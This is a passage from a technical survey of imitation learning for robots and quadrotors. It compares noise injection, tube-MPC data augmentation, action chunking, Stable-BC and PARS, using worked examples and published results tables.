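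All methods used the same total number of expert trajectories. Noise injection collected them in one batch, half of them without noise, while DAgger and DART collected them in five equal rounds and trained between rounds. DAgger used an equal mixture of expert and learner control, which had worked well in preliminary tests.

On HalfCheetah, the noise levels ranged from 0 to 1. With large enough noise, performance was considerably better than with plain behavior cloning and matched that of DAgger and DART. This supports the theoretical case for large noise.

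A separate test with σ = 0.5 varied the share of undisturbed runs from 0 to 100%. A mixture helped, but once there were enough disturbed runs, the exact share made little difference. The errors caused by training only on disturbed runs may therefore be small in practice, at least for this task.

On Humanoid, simple noise injection was more reliable than the iterative methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to DAgger's learners producing poor runs and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively. An early learner with half the control may soon make the robot fall, and labels collected once it is falling are of little use. There are only five rounds, so such runs use up much of the budget.

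On Humanoid, the noise had to be small enough that the expert could usually keep its balance. Zhang and colleagues used noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, and chose the highest so that the data still contained 80% of the possible steps. At that level, the expert fell in some runs.

These results show that one round of data collection can be enough, but feedback from the learner may still help, a question Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. Comparing methods by number of trajectories also somewhat favors noise injection, because the count omits the extra datasets collected to find a good noise level. Collecting them takes little effort in a simulator.

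The noise also produces data only near the expert's path. In the one-dimensional system, noise of one centimeter produces typical offsets of 1.15 centimeters, so the recordings contain nothing like the half-meter offset that a gust could cause. A linear learner would still respond correctly at that distance, but a network might not. DAgger can collect labels that far away if its learner drifts there during training.

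### When the expert is an optimizer

Noise injection works only if the expert reacts to the disturbance. The experts on HalfCheetah and Humanoid were feedback policies, which react to it, but an open-loop plan does not.

For the one-dimensional system, the optimal plan from x = 0 is to apply zero action at every step. If an engineer executes this plan with independent noise of one centimeter per step, the typical offset after 50 steps is about 2.6 meters, compared with 1.15 centimeters under the feedback expert. Every recorded action is still zero, so the learner fits a gain of zero. This dataset is worse than the undisturbed one because it contains hundreds of states with wrong labels.

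An engineer with a trajectory optimizer can get the expert's corrections to disturbances in two ways. The one that takes less computation is to use the feedback gains from iterative LQR and execute u_t + K_t(x − x_t) plus noise. The noise must be small enough to keep the system where the gains are valid, and this method gives no correction for a control whose gain the solver has set to zero.

MPC is the more general choice because it replans from each disturbed state. It already solves an optimization at every step even without disturbances, so adding them takes little extra computing time.

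However, the guarantee assumes a smooth expert, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MPC isn't strictly smooth. If a quadrotor's tilt is limited to 20 degrees, the MPC's response to a growing offset increases until it reaches the limit, then abruptly stops increasing. The derivative jumps at that point, so no single gain describes the response on both sides. Zhang and colleagues expect their results to extend to piecewise smooth policies, but they have not proved it.

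Obstacles cause larger jumps in the expert's actions. Near a pillar, a small disturbance can push the quadrotor across the line where an MPC expert switches from passing on the left to passing on the right. Noise can therefore create conflicting labels even if all the undisturbed demonstrations would have passed on the same side.

Limits on the actions also distort the noise. A quadrotor at full thrust cannot execute a positive disturbance, so only negative ones take effect. The average disturbance is then negative instead of zero, and the quadrotor tends to fall below its path. The labels remain correct, but the data mostly cover states below the path.

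Contact also makes the dynamics non-smooth. While a robot's finger presses on a cube, a small change in the finger's movement changes the force on the cube, but after a slightly larger change the finger loses contact and no longer affects the cube. The Gramian uses slopes measured on the undisturbed path, so it cannot predict this loss of contact. The noise may produce useful examples of regaining contact, but only if the expert can plan from the new situation. The cube-turning planner of Zhu and colleagues often could not, so it would be unsuitable as an expert for disturbed demonstrations.

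Zhang and colleagues tried noise injection on one manipulation task, hanging a tool on a frame in robomimic. Their expert was a network trained on the human demonstrations, and they added noise of size 0.05 to half of its 50 runs. The noise could improve success there too. But the actions in this setup were desired positions, which a fast low-level controller followed, so the system was already fairly tolerant of disturbances.

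They also describe a conflict between disturbing the expert and training a learner to predict a long sequence of actions from a single state. In a disturbed run, the expert's later actions respond to noise that had not occurred when the sequence began. The learner cannot predict these actions, so a useful recovery looks like random variation in its training data.

### Damage during data collection

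Noise injection keeps the expert in control but deliberately disturbs the machine. An optimal path often passes close to an obstacle, which leaves little room for disturbances. For a smooth, incrementally stable expert, disturbances of at most r per step move the state by at most Cr/(1 − ρ). In the one-dimensional example this bound is 2r, so a path that clears a wall by five centimeters tolerates disturbances of up to 2.5 centimeters per step. Larger noise requires a wider safety margin in the optimizer's constraints, and the demonstrations then no longer show the optimal path.

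On a real robot, noise added to the expert's actions can break a glass or make the robot drop a tool, even if the expert would have corrected the error a moment later. In simulation, a collision only wastes a run. Zhang and colleagues caution that equally strong noise in every action direction may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots, and they leave practical methods for such tasks as an open problem.

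One option is to vary the noise during the run. For example, it could be strong while a robot arm moves through free space and weak while the arm holds something fragile. But the training data would then contain the fewest recoveries in the part of the task where mistakes do the most damage.

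## Computing recovery examples from the optimizer's own solution

Noise injection has to push the system off its path to show how the expert would bring it back, but a trajectory optimizer can often calculate this. The derivative of its solution with respect to the state gives the correction for each unit of deviation. In a figure-of-eight flight, for example, it gives the degrees of extra tilt required per centimeter of sideways offset at every moment. A pilot can demonstrate the flight but could hardly write down these numbers.

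### From one trajectory to many examples

The simplest method uses the feedback gains from iterative LQR to label states the system never visited. For each time step, the engineer picks states x near the planned state x_t and labels each one with

u = u_t + K_t(x − x_t)

The learner then trains by ordinary behavior cloning on the original pairs and the computed ones together.

Suppose that at step 40 the plan has the quadrotor three meters to the right of the center, moving right at one meter per second and tilted eight degrees to the right. The gains are −5 degrees per meter of position and −3 degrees per meter per second of speed. The engineer samples a state in which the aircraft is at 3.2 meters and moving at 0.9 meters per second. The label is

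8 − 5 × 0.2 − 3 × (−0.1) = 7.3 degrees

The aircraft is too far to the right, which calls for one degree less tilt, but it is also slower than planned, which calls for 0.3 degrees more. With 16 samples per step, a 70-step flight yields 1,120 additional examples without further flying or optimization.

These samples change what the training loss measures. Suppose the sampled offsets are small and random, with independent components that have mean zero and standard deviation s. If e_t is the learner's action error at x_t and K̂_t its derivative there, the expected squared error on a sampled pair is about

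‖e_t‖² + s²‖K̂_t − K_t‖²

where the second norm adds up the squares of all the matrix entries. Behavior cloning on the path alone has only the first term, which is why it leaves the learner's gain open. TaSIL, the method of Pfrommer and colleagues, puts a derivative term into the loss directly, and so does the Sobolev training of Le Hellard and colleagues. Matching derivatives avoids the choice of where to sample. However, a network can have the right slope exactly on the path and a different slope ten centimeters away, whereas a sample at ten centimeters tests the response there. Sampling also works with unmodified training code.

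Because of the factor s², samples within a millimeter of the path barely penalize a wrong gain. Noise injection has the same problem when the noise is too small. Samples too far from the path have unreliable labels.

Carius, Farshidian and Hutter introduced MPC-Net, an early example of such sampling, in 2020. Tagliabue and How report that its developers found that sampling states and actions near the iterative LQR solution reduces the number of demonstrations DAgger needs. Guided policy search had already drawn samples around such trajectories in 2013. But neither method derives the sampling region from the disturbances the machine will face.

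### A tube around the plan

Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, obtain that region from *robust tube MPC*, a form of MPC that leaves room for disturbances of limited size. For a linear model, x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, it works like this:

1. The engineer sets a bound on the disturbance w_t. In the 2023 version of the method, the bound for the quadrotor is a force of 35% of its weight, about as much as its actuators can safely resist.
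2. LQR supplies a fixed gain K. The engineer then looks for a set Z of deviations that the system cannot leave: if δ is in Z, then (A + BK)δ + w is also in Z for every permitted w.
3. At each step, the optimizer plans states x̄_t and actions ū_t as if there were no disturbance, but with tighter limits. The planned states keep a distance from the state limits, and the planned actions leave some thrust and tilt in reserve for corrections.
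4. A secondary controller executes u = ū_t + K(x − x̄_t).

The *tube* consists of the set Z placed around each planned state. As long as the disturbances stay within the bound, the secondary controller keeps the system inside the tube. An ordinary MPC plan starts exactly at the current state, but this plan only has to start close enough for the current state to lie in the tube.

In the one-dimensional system x' = 1.1x + u with the expert u = −0.6x, suppose disturbances can move the system by up to one centimeter per step. The tube then extends two centimeters to each side of the plan, because the expert reduces a two-centimeter offset to one, and a disturbance can add at most one centimeter back. If a wall stands five centimeters from the center, the plan has to stay within three centimeters of the center. If the actuator can move the system by at most three centimeters per step, the plan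 may use only 1.8, because a correction at the edge of the tube takes 1.2.

The engineer samples states from the tube and labels them using the secondary controller. The recording from x = 0 contained 50 copies of (0, 0). Sampling both edges of the tube at every step adds 50 copies of (2, −1.2) and 50 of (−2, 1.2), in centimeters, and any one of the added pairs is enough to determine the gain.

For the quadrotor, Tagliabue and colleagues approximate Z by a box in the eight-dimensional state space and estimate the box's size by simulating the controlled system under random disturbances. Their *dense* sampling uses all 256 corners of the box, while *sparse* sampling uses the centers of its 16 faces. Both concentrate on large deviations because those are what a strong disturbance would cause.

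The learner's own mistakes also count as disturbances. In the one-dimensional example, if the wind pushes by up to 0.7 centimeters, the action error can be at most 0.3. This is the tube condition of Pfrommer and colleagues, but the engineer can now compute the tube and fill it with data. A low average training error still doesn't guarantee that the network meets the condition everywhere. Tagliabue and How leave formal certificates for the finished network to future work.

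### One demonstration instead of twenty

Tagliabue and How tested several remedies in the same comparison where plain behavior cloning failed completely in strong wind. All the learners copied the same robust expert. One remedy was *domain randomization*, which means varying the simulated conditions during data collection. Here, they applied random wind forces from the same range as in the test. They also tested samples from a region only 5% as wide as the tube, with labels from the same secondary controller.

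| Training data | Success in wind | Extra cost in wind | Demonstrations for full success in wind | The same with changed drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0% | 22.8% | Not reached | 18 |
| DAgger | 97.6% | 13.6% | Not reached | 9 |
| Cloning, random wind | 98.7% | 6.8% | 15 | 14 |
| DAgger, random wind | 99.1% | 6.7% | 20 | 9 |
| Cloning, narrow samples | 53.5% | 27.5% | Not reached | 3 |
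| Cloning, sparse tube samples | 99.9% | 6.2% | 1 | 1 |

The extra cost is relative to the expert's own cost, and the first two columns of results describe the policies after training had converged.

The narrow samples are the most informative control. They came from the same controller as the wide samples and were equal in number, so the difference between 53.5% and 99.9% comes from where the samples were located. The wide samples include deviations as large as those the wind causes.

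Sparse sampling reduces training time by less than it reduces the number of demonstrations. With DAgger, it took 3.8 seconds, compared with 10.8 seconds for about ten demonstrations of DAgger with random wind. Dense sampling took 114 seconds, because the network trained on 256 extra examples per step, and it was no more successful. In the 2021 experiments, cloning with dense samples had a cost 25.6% above the expert's, compared with 4.2% for sparse samples. Tagliabue and colleagues suspect that the small network lacked the capacity to fit so many extreme states, or that the extra data made training harder.

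The number of demonstrations matters much more on a real machine than in a fast simulator, where a few seconds make little difference. For one test, Tagliabue and How recorded a single circular flight in the laboratory and computed the additional examples from it. The learner then flew the circle with a hanging load or a drag board attached, neither of which was in the demonstration. DAgger would have required flights by a half-trained learner, and domain randomization would have required disturbing the real aircraft.

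They also compared simulation-trained policies in longer real flights with wind of up to ten meters per second, a 250-gram load or extra drag. On a circular path, the learner trained on one demonstration had an average horizontal distance of 3.6 to 6.7 centimeters from the expert's path. The learner trained on 20 demonstrations with random wind stayed about as close, averaging 3.5 to 5.9 centimeters.

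Where the circle passed close to the limits of the flight space, the robust expert stayed away from those limits and missed the desired path by 27 centimeters on average, even in still air, compared with 15 centimeters for ordinary MPC. But ordinary MPC broke the position limits when the aircraft carried a load in wind, and the robust expert didn't.

### When every label would need an optimization

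A flip takes the aircraft too far from level flight for a linear model with one fixed gain, so Tagliabue and How use a nonlinear version of robust tube MPC. An optimizer plans the whole flip once, which takes about six seconds. The secondary controller is also an MPC, and it solves an optimization at every step to bring the aircraft back to the plan. Labeling each sampled state exactly would mean solving the secondary controller's optimization again.

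They avoid this with an approximation based on *sensitivities*, an idea Krishnamoorthy had earlier explored for ordinary MPC. Let κ(x) be the first action that the MPC computes from the state x. After solving from the visited state x_t, the software also computes the derivative

K_t = ∂κ/∂x at x_t

and labels nearby states with κ(x_t) + K_t(x − x_t).

The solver has already computed most of what this derivative requires. To find its solution, it approximated the dynamics and limits as linear and the objective as quadratic. The software reuses this simplified problem, shifts one component of the starting state and solves for the resulting change in the plan. The change in the first action gives one column of K_t, so a state with ten components takes ten such calculations.

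Computing the whole matrix takes 2.28 milliseconds on average, about 32% as long as the full optimization. The software does this once per step, and each further label takes only a matrix multiplication. For a flip of 150 steps with 25 samples each, computing the derivatives takes about a third of a second, while 3,750 full optimizations would take about 27 seconds.

The approximation's error can grow with the square of the distance between the planned and sampled states, so a label that is wrong by 0.1 degrees at 10 centimeters may be wrong by 1.6 degrees at 40. The approximation also assumes that the same limits are active in both states. Suppose the aircraft can tilt by at most 20 degrees, the planned tilt is 18, and a sampled state requires 5 degrees more. The linear formula gives 23 degrees, but the optimizer would command 20 and might adjust the thrust to compensate.

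A more careful version solves the simplified problem separately for each sample, with the limits included. This handles changes in which limits are active and is still faster than a full optimization. Tagliabue and How used the plain linear labels for the flip, but their plan kept some thrust in reserve, which should have made sudden changes in the active limits less common.

A *fine-tuning* stage is meant to correct the remaining errors. The learner first trains on one demonstration and its computed neighbors. The engineer then discards this data, records new demonstrations with exact labels, and continues training the same network on them. The approximate labels therefore only give the network a good starting point.

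### Learning a flip from two demonstrations

In simulation, the team tested the flip in still air and in wind of up to 30% of the aircraft's weight:

| Method | Demonstrations | Success, still air / wind | Extra cost, still air / wind | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, random wind | 100 | 100% / 97% | 634% / 1,277% | 810 s |
| DAgger, random wind | 200 | 100% / 99% | 91% / 274% | 1,970 s |
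| Cloning, 100 narrow samples per step | 2 | 100% / 85% | 6% / 312% | 512 s |
| DAgger, 25 tube samples per step | 1 | 100% / 100% | 579% / 160% | 92 s |
| DAgger, 25 tube samples per step | 2 | 100% / 100% | 366% / 122% | 96 s |
| DAgger, 25 tube samples per step | 10 | 100% / 100% | 110% / 100% | 124 s |

Tube sampling reached full success faster than any other method. But success only meant that the aircraft stayed within its state limits, and an extra cost of 366% means the learner's cost was more than four times the expert's. Tagliabue and How describe the results as close to the expert's performance, which seems generous for the version trained on two demonstrations.

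In still air, the learner with narrow samples was much closer to the expert, but it failed more often in wind. The best sampling region therefore depends on where the policy will fly. With tube samples, additional exact demonstrations reduced the cost considerably without harming robustness.

The policy trained on two demonstrations then flew on the real quadrotor. It completed the flip five times in a row, turning the full 360 degrees in about half a second. It also succeeded in all three attempts with a hanging load and all three with a drag surface. The team had increased the gains of the low-level attitude controller for the flights with attachments, so that robustness did not come from the learned policy alone.

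### Adding the camera image

To train a policy that acts on camera images, the engineer has to produce both a label and the image that the camera would have recorded for every sampled state. Pomerleau produced such images for a van by shifting road views with a simple geometric model.

Tagliabue and How (2022), in *Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning*, extended this method to a quadrotor with a downward-facing camera. They built a three-dimensional model of a room from 145 images taken during one real flight. For each state sampled from the tube, software rendered the view from that position and angle, and the secondary controller supplied the action. The learner received the image and noisy measurements of speed and tilt, but had to infer the quadrotor's position from the image.

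The tube also had to account for measurement errors. If x is the true state, x̂ the expert's estimate of it and x̄ the planned state, the total deviation is

x − x̄ = (x − x̂) + (x̂ − x̄)

The secondary controller can only act on the estimate x̂, so estimation errors widen the tube. The benefit is that the samples prepare the learner for deviations caused by poor measurements as well as by wind.

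The learner flew a 30-second figure of eight in wind with a force of 15 to 20% of the aircraft's weight. After 150 demonstrations, plain cloning succeeded 0.8% of the time, DAgger 17%, and DAgger with random wind 91%. With tube samples and two demonstrations, success rates ranged from 94.5% to 99.5%, depending on the version. The best of the other methods needed more than twice as much training time to become about as robust.

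All these flights were simulated, and the test images came from the same model of the room as the training images. The experiment therefore shows that the added views teach recovery, but it doesn't test whether a real camera's images resemble those views closely enough.

### Learning controllers instead of actions

All the methods so far teach the network to respond to deviations by showing it states off the path. The network can instead output the feedback rule itself. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023), Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues study a learner that predicts a planned action ū, a planned state x̄ and a gain matrix K̄ for each of the next several steps. The machine then executes

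u = ū + K̄(x − x̄)

If a gust pushes the quadrotor aside during this sequence, the predicted gain corrects the deviation before the network has processed the new state.

The demonstrations don't have to come from an optimizer, as long as some procedure can compute stabilizing gains along each recorded trajectory, such as LQR's backward calculation with a known model. Computing the gains avoids the ambiguity in Simchowitz and colleagues' challenging pair of systems, which produce identical recordings but require different gains.

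The network still has to choose a suitable sequence each time it observes the state again. Demonstrations may pass a pillar on either side, so Block and colleagues let the learner choose at random between complete sequences, each with its own gains. For example, it can choose the left route with 70% probability and the right route with 30%, without averaging the two.

Their Theorem 1 requires these probabilities to change gradually with the observation. Let H be the number of sequences in a run, and let γ(ε) be the largest change in the probabilities when the observation changes by ε. For a small enough ε and long enough sequences, the chance that the learner and the expert differ by more than ε at any given time step is at most

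H · γ(ε) + sum of the H prediction errors

when one pairs their random choices as favorably as possible. Each prediction error measures how often the predicted controllers differ too much from those computed for the expert, given the observations in the expert's runs. The permitted difference is ε divided by a constant that depends on how well the gains stabilize the system.

For example, a 70-step run with seven steps per sequence has ten sequences. If γ(ε) is 0.002 and each prediction error is 0.003, the bound is 5%, and doubling the length of the run raises it to 10%. With a fixed error per sequence, the bound grows only linearly with the horizon, even if the system would be unstable without the gains.

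A learner can satisfy the condition on γ by adding random noise to its observations, both in training and in use. If the noise has a standard deviation of ten centimeters, two observations one millimeter apart look almost the same, and the probabilities can differ by at most 0.005. However, the noise also gives the learner less precise information about its position. Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for the learner with added noise, including a term for the error that the noise causes.

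On a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a network that predicted gains did better after one demonstration than a network that predicted only actions did after ten. Block and colleagues also tested the noise on three robot manipulation tasks, where adding it in use as well as in training helped once the noise was strong enough to matter. But the actions in those tasks were desired positions that existing low-level controllers followed, so the results are not evidence about computed gains.

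### Where computed labels fail

These gains depend on a model of the dynamics. If the model underestimates how strongly the aircraft reacts to a tilt command, the computed corrections may overshoot. Tube MPC can treat moderate model errors as part of the disturbance, and the learner in the comparison above handled a drag coefficient different from the one in training. But the tube only protects against errors within the disturbance bound.

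If that bound is too small, the samples stay too close to the path, and the learner fails in strong wind as it did with narrow samples. If it is too large, the tube may not fit between the obstacles, and then no plan can satisfy the tightened limits. A wide tube also gives the network more to learn and applies the linear labels further from the states where the solver computed them.

Near an obstacle, the linear formula gives more consistent labels than solving again. Labels computed from one plan all follow the planned route around a pillar, even at states where a new optimization would switch to the other side. However, two demonstrations that pass on opposite sides can still produce overlapping tubes with conflicting labels, and the formula can assign a reasonable-looking action to a state inside the pillar.

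Contact is the hardest case. If a robot's finger slips off a cube, the correct response may be to lift the finger, move it around the cube and press again from another side. No small adjustment to the original action produces that movement, so labels based on the old gains can be wrong even if the solver computed those gains accurately.

Walking robots touch the ground in a more regular pattern. Tagliabue and colleagues list MPC-Net among the methods researchers have used to control a legged robot. But a gain computed for a swinging leg is wrong once the foot has hit the ground early. Tagliabue and How's experiments involve only flying, where such sudden changes in contact don't occur.

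For tasks with many contacts, computing new trajectories is safer than extrapolating from an old one. Yang and colleagues computed new trajectories for handling objects, and Pua and Khadiv did so for walking.

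## Remedies that need no new demonstrations

When the optimizer is unavailable or impractical to run again, an engineer has only the recordings. The engineer can still change how often the learner observes the state, what the training loss penalizes, or which examples to derive from the recordings. These methods cannot work for every system, because in some unstable systems exponential error growth is unavoidable for any learner trained only on undisturbed demonstrations. They depend on something beyond the recordings, such as a machine that settles by itself or knowledge of how it moves.

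### Acting several times before looking again

With *action chunking*, the network predicts the next several actions from one state, and the machine executes some or all of them open loop before the network receives a new state. Frequent feedback only helps if the network responds correctly to deviations, and behavior cloning may have taught it the wrong response. Action chunking can therefore help even though it goes against the usual advice in control engineering, which is to use feedback as often as possible.

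Take the earlier example of a system that settles by itself, x' = 0.9x + u, with a learner whose gain of +0.2 makes offsets grow by 10% per step. Now let it predict chunks. Suppose it expects the offset to halve at every step, so that from an offset x it plans the actions 0.2x, 0.1x, 0.05x and so on. All of them push the wrong way, but they fade:

| Actions per chunk | Change in the offset per chunk | A 1 cm offset after 50 steps |
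|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.10 | 1.17 m |
| 2 | × 1.09 | 8.6 cm |
| 5 | × 0.87 | 2.5 mm |
| 10 | × 0.52 | 0.4 mm |

A learner that observes the state at every step responds to the offset it has just enlarged by pushing again at full strength. If it executes longer chunks of actions between observations, this error occurs less often and the system's own damping has time to reduce the offset.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. It assumes that the system is incrementally stable without control, with the constants C and ρ, and that the slope of every policy is at most L. The learner's chunks must also be the actions that some policy would take in some imagined system, and that policy must stabilize the imagined system. If the executed chunks have a length of

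ℓ > log(poly(L, C)) / log(1/ρ)

then

execution error ≤ c × on-expert error

Here poly(L, C) is an unspecified polynomial, and c depends on the stability and slope constants but not on the horizon T. Both errors are sums of squared differences over the run, and the on-expert error covers all the actions in each chunk.

Chunks can be short because their required length grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the learner's wrong actions can enlarge an offset, compared with no control. In the example, this factor is at most 1.5 and the system shrinks offsets by 10% per step, so chunks longer than log 1.5 / log(1/0.9), or 3.8 steps, are enough. A factor ten times as large would require chunks 22 steps longer.

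The errors can fade even if the imagined system doesn't resemble the real one. They did so in the example above, although the learner was wrong about both the correct response and the effect of its actions. Such mistakes still matter because they raise the on-expert error. The assumption that the learner's chunks fit a stable imagined system is harder to justify, since ordinary training doesn't enforce it. Zhang and colleagues suggest either adding a loss term to enforce it or relying on the network's tendency to learn such behavior anyway.

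### Hanging a tool and running

The theorem's condition concerns the number of actions executed, not the number predicted, so a network that predicts ten actions but executes only one belongs in the first row of the table.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on robomimic's tool-hanging task. They trained networks with different prediction lengths on 100 runs of a deterministic expert, then varied how many of the predicted actions the robot executed. Longer predictions had some effect, but executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success. Because the expert acted only on the current state and the learner received the full state, the benefit can't come entirely from hidden information or from human habits such as pausing.

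Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose actions drive the joints directly and whose motion is unstable without feedback. In the system x' = 1.1x + u, a one-centimeter error in the first step of a ten-step chunk grows to 2.4 centimeters before the policy observes the state again. An expert that observed the state at every step would have reduced the error to 0.02 millimeters by then.

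### Why many robot arms are suitable

In the tool-hanging task, the actions are desired positions of the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller tracks them. Suppose this controller covers half the remaining distance in each step. Two arms that start four centimeters apart and receive the same sequence of desired positions are two centimeters apart after one step and about one millimeter apart after five. The policy controls the arm and its tracking controller together, and that combined system is stable even if the arm alone is not.

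However, the low-level controller stabilizes only the arm. If a cup slips from the gripper, the hand continues along the commanded path without it. Commanding an absolute position pulls the arm toward one place, whereas commanding a displacement from the current position preserves any existing offset. The quadrotor described earlier is a less suitable case because its policy commands thrust and tilt. If a gust gives it sideways speed, it will keep drifting off the path until the policy receives its next observation. A policy that sent desired positions to a tracking controller would avoid this problem if the controller could handle the gust.

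### Chunks or old observations

Chunking also makes the learner act on older observations, and this may account for much of its benefit. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, compared it with a *delayed policy*, which computes a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps ago. They trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations. The delay was either fixed or chosen at random at every step:

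| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 manipulation tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic, moving a can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic, placing a square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic, hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

In the one-dimensional example, a delay helps because the action that the learner predicts three steps ahead is only 0.025 times the offset it saw, which is too weak to make offsets grow. Lazzati and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that do not amplify deviations by themselves but need not shrink them either. In the worst case, the error of a policy that looks at every step can grow like 2^T. They prove a single worst-case bound for both chunks and delays of k steps, which grows like (k + 1)^(T/k), provided the learner predicts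 the expert's actions well that far ahead. At T = 50 and k = 10, the first expression is about a quadrillion and the second about 160,000.

A fixed delay was not enough for hanging a tool. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to an effect like that of an *ensemble*, a group of models whose predictions are combined. A chunking network learns to predict each action from many earlier observations, and a random delay uses all of these predictions in turn. Averaging the predictions worked much worse, with 42.2% success. Training several separate chunking networks and combining them raised success to 87.6%.

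Tests with a real robot arm gave the same ranking. In three tasks with 50 demonstrations each, a fixed delay worked better than acting on the latest observation but generally worse than chunking, and a random delay matched or exceeded chunking. But at control rates of 50 to 60 actions per second, delays could no longer replace chunking, perhaps because people update their movements much less often than that.

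Part of chunking's benefit comes from human pauses. In one task, the demonstrator stopped briefly at a drawer handle before pulling. The current observation barely changes during the pause, but one from before it helps to predict when the pause ends. An optimizer's demonstrations rarely contain such pauses, so this part of the benefit should be smaller for them. But across the Libero-90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much older observations helped to predict the demonstrator's actions and how much chunking improved success. This result and Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used a deterministic expert, suggest that chunking can also help learners trained on an optimizer's output.

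### Penalizing instability during training

Chunking limits the damage from a wrong response to deviations, while *Stable-BC*, the method of Mehta and colleagues, tries to prevent the learner from acquiring one. It adds what the standard loss lacks, a penalty based on the matrix that governs small deviations around each recorded state. Any eigenvalue σ of this matrix with a positive real part increases the loss:

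minimize Σ [ ‖π_θ(x) − u‖² + λ Σ_j max(0, Re σ_j) ]

The outer sum covers the recorded pairs, the inner sum covers the eigenvalues, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A continuous-time counterpart of x' = 1.1x + u has a single eigenvalue, 0.1 + k, where k is the learner's gain. The recording from x = 0 fits every gain equally well, but the penalty is positive for any gain above −0.1. A learner that starts with a gain of 0 therefore moves to −0.1, where the penalty reaches zero and training stops. At that gain, offsets neither grow nor shrink, so an error of one millimeter per step would add up to five centimeters over 50 steps. An engineer could avoid this by also penalizing eigenvalues just below zero.

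Eigenvalues at individual states only roughly indicate whether a deviation will grow over a whole run, because the matrix changes along the path. A sequence of different matrices can amplify a deviation even if each one, applied repeatedly, would make it die out.

The method needs a model of the robot's dynamics but does not require a model of the surroundings. Without one, it penalizes instability only in the robot's own motion and adds a penalty on how strongly that motion depends on the surroundings. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that stability can conflict with the task. A robot that plays air hockey could reduce the second penalty to zero by ignoring the puck, so the weights have to balance stability against the task.

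They tested Stable-BC in several settings:

- **Driving.** A simulated car had to cross an intersection with a human driver. Stable-BC had lower costs than plain cloning, including when the driver behaved differently from the one in training or the car started outside the training region.
- **Quadrotor.** With seven obstacles and random noise on the actions, Stable-BC achieved higher success rates from fewer demonstrations than DART, which disturbs the expert during data collection. But Stable-BC also received the dynamics model, so the two methods did not have the same information.
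- **Air hockey.** Ten people each taught a real robot arm to hit a puck repeatedly. With 15 to 120 seconds of data, Stable-BC made more consecutive hits than plain cloning. With the combined 20 minutes of data from all ten people, the two performed about equally well.

The last result suggests that the penalty mainly makes up for missing data, and it may not be enough for harder tasks. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (Park and Lee, 2026) compared policies on 51 simulated manipulation tasks. Stable-BC succeeded 9.8% of the time, and plain cloning of single actions succeeded 0.5% of the time. Ordinary policies that executed chunks of 20 actions succeeded roughly 48 to 59% of the time.

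### Diffusion policies and useful randomness

Another option is a more flexible network, such as a diffusion policy. Simchowitz and colleagues used a version of their challenging pair of systems to test whether diffusion policies help even when the expert is smooth and deterministic. They measured the largest deviation in p, which the expert keeps at zero.

Errors compounded strongly in an ordinary network trained on squared error. A diffusion policy that executed one action at a time did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. As in the similar experiment described earlier, random actions still did better than every learned policy. The experiment therefore shows that the form of the policy matters, but not that any of these forms solves the problem.

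Randomness could help partly because a random policy can try different corrections. In the earlier example with the unknown sign, the next offset is either 1.5x + u or −1.5x + u. A learner that flips a coin at every step to choose between the actions 1.5x and −1.5x has an even chance of removing the offset completely. Otherwise the offset triples. A one-millimeter offset exceeds one meter only after seven wrong guesses in a row, which has a 1 in 128 chance. The size of the random action depends on the state, unlike noise that is the same everywhere. A deterministic policy can do something similar by switching the action's sign between narrow bands of distance from zero, but its actions then change abruptly.

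Trained diffusion policies may not do this. Lazzati and colleagues found that theirs rarely produced clearly different actions for the same observation, so the advantage on ordinary manipulation tasks may come from something else.

### Leaving the way back open

Instead of changing the policy, an engineer can invent deviations and ask the learner to return from them. The method of Park and Lee, *PARS*, does this for policies that predict a sequence of desired joint positions. For each recorded example, it adds a small random error to the robot's reading of its own joints and gripper and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged. The network predicts 20 steps from this altered observation. The loss then compares only the last ten with the demonstration:

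loss = error on all 20 steps from the true observation + λ × error on the last 10 steps from the altered observation

Suppose a demonstration turns a joint from 10 to 30 degrees at one degree per step, and the starting reading is altered from 10 to 12 degrees. The last ten predicted positions should still run from 21 to 30, so the network has to remove the two-degree difference before then, but the loss doesn't constrain how. Conventional noise augmentation instead uses the whole demonstrated sequence as the target, which mainly trains the network to ignore the altered reading.

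For small alterations and a squared loss, the extra term penalizes the derivative of the last ten positions with respect to the starting position, which discourages the end of the motion from depending on where it began. PARS can therefore teach a response to deviations without the expert's gains, which other methods described earlier require. It assumes only that the robot should be back on the demonstrated path after ten steps.

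Diffusion policies need an additional step because they train on complete target sequences, and the demonstrations don't include the first half of the return to the demonstrated trajectory. Park and Lee therefore let the current policy generate a sequence, adjust it so that its second half matches the demonstration more closely, and use the result as the target.

They trained six kinds of policy on 100 demonstrations for each of 51 tasks from RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The demonstrations came from the benchmark's built-in generator instead of people. The figures are average success rates:

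| Policy | Without PARS | With PARS | Conventional noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 58.0% | 66.9% | 60.0% |
| Streaming flow | 49.8% | 61.6% | 46.7% |
| Transformer | 57.4% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| ACT | 58.8% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Diffusion | 47.6% | 56.0% | 46.2% |
| Diffusion with filtered samples | 53.5% | 60.2% | 56.7% |

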